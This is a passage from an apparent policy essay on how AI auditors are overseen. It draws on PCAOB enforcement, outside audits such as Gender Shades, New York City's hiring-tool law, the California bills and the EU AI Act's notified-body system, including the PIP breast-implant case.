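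Actual fines are far smaller. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports $83 million in penalties from 134 audit cases between January 2022 and July 2025, under the chair who imposed about three quarters of all such penalties in the board's history. That is about $620,000 a case, though many of the cases concerned small firms or minor offences. If an auditor has a 5% chance of being caught, a fine of that size deters only lenient passes worth less than about $31,000. Fines alone are therefore not enough of a deterrent, but an auditor who is caught may also lose clients, face lawsuits or be barred from the profession.

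A young AI audit firm probably couldn't pay a $40 million fine. For frontier AI, it would be better to inspect a large share of audits, which is feasible because there will be few of them. If a handful of developers each had one audit a year, an overseer would have less to read in a year than the PCAOB reads in a month. The power to bar a firm from auditing also matters more than the power to fine it when the firm has little money but hopes for years of work.

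This arithmetic helps answer the old objection that every overseer needs another overseer, without end. Each layer only needs to check a sample of the layer below. If every layer rechecks a tenth of the work below it at the same cost per audit, all the extra layers together add about 11% to the cost of auditing (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on).

Inexpensive layers of oversight are useless if they all answer to the same people. The PCAOB employees in the KPMG case were paid by the board but wanted their next job at the firm. Kramer has a similar worry about the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB and can overturn its findings. A lenient SEC would therefore weaken two layers at once. Each layer needs a separate source of funding and the power to impose serious penalties. The chain of oversight can then end with a body that publishes enough for outsiders to detect its failures. Kramer could question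 the PCAOB's figures only because the law requires the PCAOB to publish them.

### Outsiders with no contract

Some of the best checks have come from people who weren't hired to do them. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate of any product was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

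Raji and colleagues recount that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US government's face recognition tests, started to measure demographic differences only after *Gender Shades*. That paper tested software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. It therefore did not measure the gap that NIST later found, but it showed that such a gap was worth looking for. An overseer that checked only whether NIST had followed its own procedures would have found nothing wrong with the earlier tests.

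When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the three companies from the first test had all cut their error rates for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, misclassified about 31% and 23% of those faces. This suggests that publicity mainly leads companies to improve when they are named, though the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Outsiders can therefore get particular products corrected quickly, but they can't be relied on to cover a whole industry.

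Outside auditors also face legal risk. Many of their audits collect data from websites automatically, which often breaks the site's terms of service, and US computer crime law may treat that as an offence. A federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the law, but a journalist whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed still felt the risk in 2022. Half of the third-party auditors in their survey lacked data or technical access they needed, compared with none of the in-house auditors. Only 11 third-party auditors answered, however, and the survey used a stricter definition than usual, excluding anyone with a contract with the auditee. Outsiders can also test only what a company has released, not its internal models or safety practices.

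Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practices. This protection is badly needed, but the condition needs care because it could exclude auditors who use new methods. In 2017, for example, established tests of face recognition did not compare demographic groups.

### The arrangements for AI so far

New York City was the first place in the United States to require audits of AI hiring tools. Its law, passed in 2021 and enforced since 2023, requires employers that use such a tool to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law specifies what to calculate, but it sets up no system for accrediting auditors or inspecting their work.

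The city did little to enforce even the requirement to have an audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's office, which is funded separately, looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, as might be expected when rejected applicants can't tell whether an audit was missing or bad. The Comptroller's review worked as a check on the department, but it only tested whether employers had met their obligations. Nobody has checked the auditors' calculations in the same way.

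In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that deal with the auditors themselves, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI developers. These bodies would compete for developers' business, as auditors do, so the scheme's value depends on whether the state is willing to withdraw approval. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors.

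The main objection to the register is that it gives auditors false credibility if they don't have to meet any standards to join. A customer who reads "registered with the State of California" will assume that someone has tested the auditor's competence. The objection has some merit. Delve says the auditors behind its disputed reports were licensed, but their licences did not help customers judge the work. PCAOB registration is a useful signal mainly because inspections follow it.

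Even without standards, a register could be useful if it required auditors to state how many audits they had done, how many clients had failed and how many hours each audit took. An auditor that passed every client after a two-day audit would then stand out.

The fullest proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, is for an AI version of the PCAOB. They want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably come under such a body. This makes the proposal more credible, though established evaluators can also gain from rules that keep out newcomers. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of audit quality. Funding from AI companies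 would give the analysts the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit, unless the money went through a pool that the companies did not control.

Congress has not decided whether evaluators should need a licence. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill there that would not require one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and by early December none of the leading proposals had become law. The case against licences is that they would slow the growth of a profession already short of experts and could exclude people like Buolamwini and Gebru. However, licensing would let the overseer punish an auditor by revoking its licence. Congress could address both concerns by requiring a licence only for audits that the law demands and leaving everyone else free to test and publish.

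A licence would also need an entry test of whether the applicant can find flaws. An overseer could model it on the hidden-objectives experiment by planting known flaws in an AI system and seeing which applicants discover them. This would give the first direct estimates of d (detection). It would not measure r (reporting), because applicants taking an exam have every reason to report what they find and no client to lose by doing so.

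## How the EU AI Act uses notified bodies

The European Union already licenses some AI auditors. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, uses conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for checking that products such as toys, lifts and medical devices meet legal requirements before they go on sale. Manufacturers are often allowed to do this check themselves, but for some riskier products a notified body must do it. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU state has designated to assess and certify products.

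The main duties have not started. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Systems on sale by the relevant date can generally stay on sale until the provider significantly changes their design.

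### From classification to the CE mark

Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, sets out the current rules. A provider has to:

1. Work out whether the system is high-risk. It is if it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, with some exceptions for minor tasks, or if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under product law.
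2. Meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and set up a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product).
3. Go through the assessment procedure that applies to that kind of system.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, which makes the provider responsible for the claim, and affix the CE mark.
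5. Repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

The procedure in step 3 makes the most difference to someone relying on the result. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks for itself that its quality system and documentation comply. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both. It can see the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If these are not enough, it can examine the trained model itself, with access close to what the successful teams had in the hidden-objectives experiment.

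Both procedures end in a CE mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer who sees no number should assume that the provider assessed itself.

### Which systems need a notified body

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and the other uses in points 2–8 of Annex III | The provider |
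| Biometric AI (point 1 of Annex III): remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess itself |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever product law requires |
| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft (Section B) | Whoever product law requires, with AI requirements arriving through separate legislation |

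A company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs must meet all the high-risk requirements, because hiring is on the Annex III list and the exceptions for minor tasks never cover systems that profile people. But the company assesses itself, signs the declaration, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling, with no outside review required beforehand. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products after they go on sale, can later demand the documents and order corrections. New York City's law on hiring tools is badly enforced, but it does require an independent audit.

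A company whose cameras compare the faces of people entering a stadium with a watchlist is carrying out remote biometric identification. If there are no official standards, or the company has applied only some of them, it must have a notified body assess the system. Once suitable standards exist and the company has followed them in full, it may assess the system itself. The requirement for an outside assessor could largely disappear once the standards are finished, although following a standard does not prove that the cameras work equally well on everyone.

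If the company intends to sell the same system to the police or to immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body, so the company can't look for a more lenient assessor. The police may use such cameras live in public places only in narrow circumstances, regardless of who assessed them.

For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in product law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. For example, software that helps doctors diagnose disease from scans normally needs to be assessed by a notified body under medical device law, and that body would check the AI requirements too. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that if product law does not require an outside assessment, the AI Act doesn't treat the AI as high-risk, however much danger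 the AI adds. Some custom-made diagnostic software is therefore not classed as high-risk, even though its mistakes could be fatal.

Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which might gain work from wider outside assessment, but the gap is visible in the text of the law. They also found that many product procedures include no audit of the quality management system. The Omnibus has since fixed much of this second problem by requiring an assessment of that system for high-risk AI in Section A products.

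### Who checks the notified body

| Who | Whom they check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Provider | Refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate |
| National accreditation body | Notified body | Certify its competence, and withdraw that recognition |
| Notifying authority in each EU state | Notified body | Designate and monitor it; restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation |
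| European Commission | Notified body, and indirectly the state that designated it | Investigate, ask the state to act, and withdraw the designation itself if the state does not |

Accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence, but it is not compulsory. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to the designation if the candidate is accredited, and two months if it is not. The notifying authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and officials who assessed a candidate may not decide on its designation.

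Article 31 of the Act sets rules for notified bodies that are stricter than anything in the Illinois law or the White House accord. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may help to design, develop or market high-risk AI, and the Act specifically names consultancy as work that might compromise their judgement. The body must always have enough people who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data. It remains fully responsible for any work it subcontracts.

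Article 31 has no specific rule on staff pay. The EU's general template for product laws includes a rule that assessors' pay must not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results, and there seems to be little reason to treat AI assessors differently. Even if a notified body is formally independent, bonuses tied to keeping clients could put an assessor in the same position as Andersen's lead partner on Enron.

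A notified body must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts liability. The Act doesn't set a minimum amount of cover or specify when someone harmed by a certified system can sue the body.

Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products, and the provider can renew them after a reassessment. Between assessments, the notified body carries out periodic audits, and the provider must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance.

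If a notified body loses its designation, it must withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Its other certificates can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that there is no risk and another notified body takes over. This protects customers from sudden disruption, but replacement notified bodies need spare capacity.

The Act requires a public list of notified bodies and what each may assess. It does not require public reports on the quality of their assessments, like those the PCAOB publishes on accounting firms, so a buyer can check that a body is designated but can't find out how good its work is.

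### The provider still chooses and pays

A provider that needs a notified body may choose any in the EU with the right designation, and it pays the fee. This gives the body the same basic incentive to please its client that made auditors lenient in Gujarat, although the rules on consultancy remove some other incentives. A provider can't apply to two bodies at once, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals, so a failed attempt would at least be hard to hide from the next assessor.

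The Omnibus makes an exception for biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work immediately if it does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer chooses it.

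This exception would make a better general rule. It needs no public money, and a notified body would have less to lose by refusing a client a certificate.

### The PIP breast implants

The EU has used notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s. The best-known failure involved a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had approval to sell breast implants made with medical-grade silicone but for years filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

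PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, in 1997 to examine its quality system. TÜV Rheinland later examined the design file too, but its job did not include testing finished implants. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected the business records. PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. French government inspectors discovered the industrial gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

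A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered that PIP was not using the approved silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

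A French court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and France's highest court quashed the reversal in 2018. In 2021, eleven years after the fraud was discovered, the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too and that it had done what the law required.

TÜV Rheinland may well have been right about most of what the law required, which is a good reason for the law to require more. It was unlikely to detect the fraud largely because it examined what PIP chose to show it. The 2017 ruling also makes liability a weak incentive to look harder, because assessors have a duty to investigate only once they have evidence that something may be wrong, and an assessor that examines less will find less of that evidence.

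If an AI provider had one model certified and sold another, it would be easier to catch than PIP was, because a notified body could open an ordinary customer account without telling the provider and repeat some of its tests. The AI Act allows extra tests during periodic audits but does not require unannounced tests. A provider that wants people to trust its certificate could ask for them in its contract with the notified body.

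### What stricter rules cost

After PIP, the EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2013 and again with a regulation adopted in 2017. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. The same lead auditor may not audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Before a body is designated, experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing it, which makes it harder for one lenient country to approve weak bodies for the whole EU market.

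The AI Act gives other states a chance to object to a designation but does not require these joint assessments. Bodies that also apply under medical device law will still go through them, but a body that assesses only biometric AI may not.

The stricter rules greatly reduced certification capacity. About 80 notified bodies had worked under the old medical device rules, but only about 20 were designated under the new ones when they took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, partly because many had applied late or sent incomplete files. In 2023 the EU extended the main transition deadline from 2024 to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Many devices therefore stayed on sale under certificates from the old system, which had failed to stop PIP.

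The AI Act could run into a similar shortage, although far fewer systems need a notified body. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. If the standards are late, every provider of new biometric AI will need a notified body when there may be very few.

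The number of bodies designated under the Act so far is hard to confirm. BSI (2026), a British certification company, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had given it temporary accreditation for biometric AI. DEKRA, a German competitor, says it was the first to receive accreditation from the same council. But accreditation is only evidence for a designation, so a provider should check the Commission's public list before paying for an assessment.

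The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation. Bodies that already assess other regulated products can use a single application where product law provides for one, and can reuse documents from earlier designations. They may also assess high-risk AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

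This is a sensible way to avoid another backlog, but a body that is good at testing lifts may know little about machine learning. The Omnibus deals with this partly through a list of codes that limit each designation to certain products and technologies. Separate codes cover systems that process images, generative AI, and emerging technologies, including AI agents. Whoever commissions an assessment should check that the body holds the codes for the system being assessed.

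### General-purpose models

Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A product built on such a model may need a notified body if it falls into one of the categories above, but the model itself needs no certificate before release. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group.

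The Act doesn't require outside evaluators for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, but developers that follow the safety chapter of a voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to use qualified independent ones. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds no one suitable. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need no designation or accreditation. This is weaker than the system for biometric cameras, though the models may pose much larger risks.

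The Commission's own powers partly make up for this. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can restrict a model or take it off the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike notified bodies, experts appointed by the Commission don't depend on the developer for their next contract.

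The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors when overseeing these products. These powers are stronger than any notified body's, but the AI Office decides when to use them. A notified body must examine every system a provider submits, while the Act sets no minimum number of models for the Commission to evaluate. The deterrent effect will depend on how many models the Commission examines and whether it has enough experts to find what developers miss.
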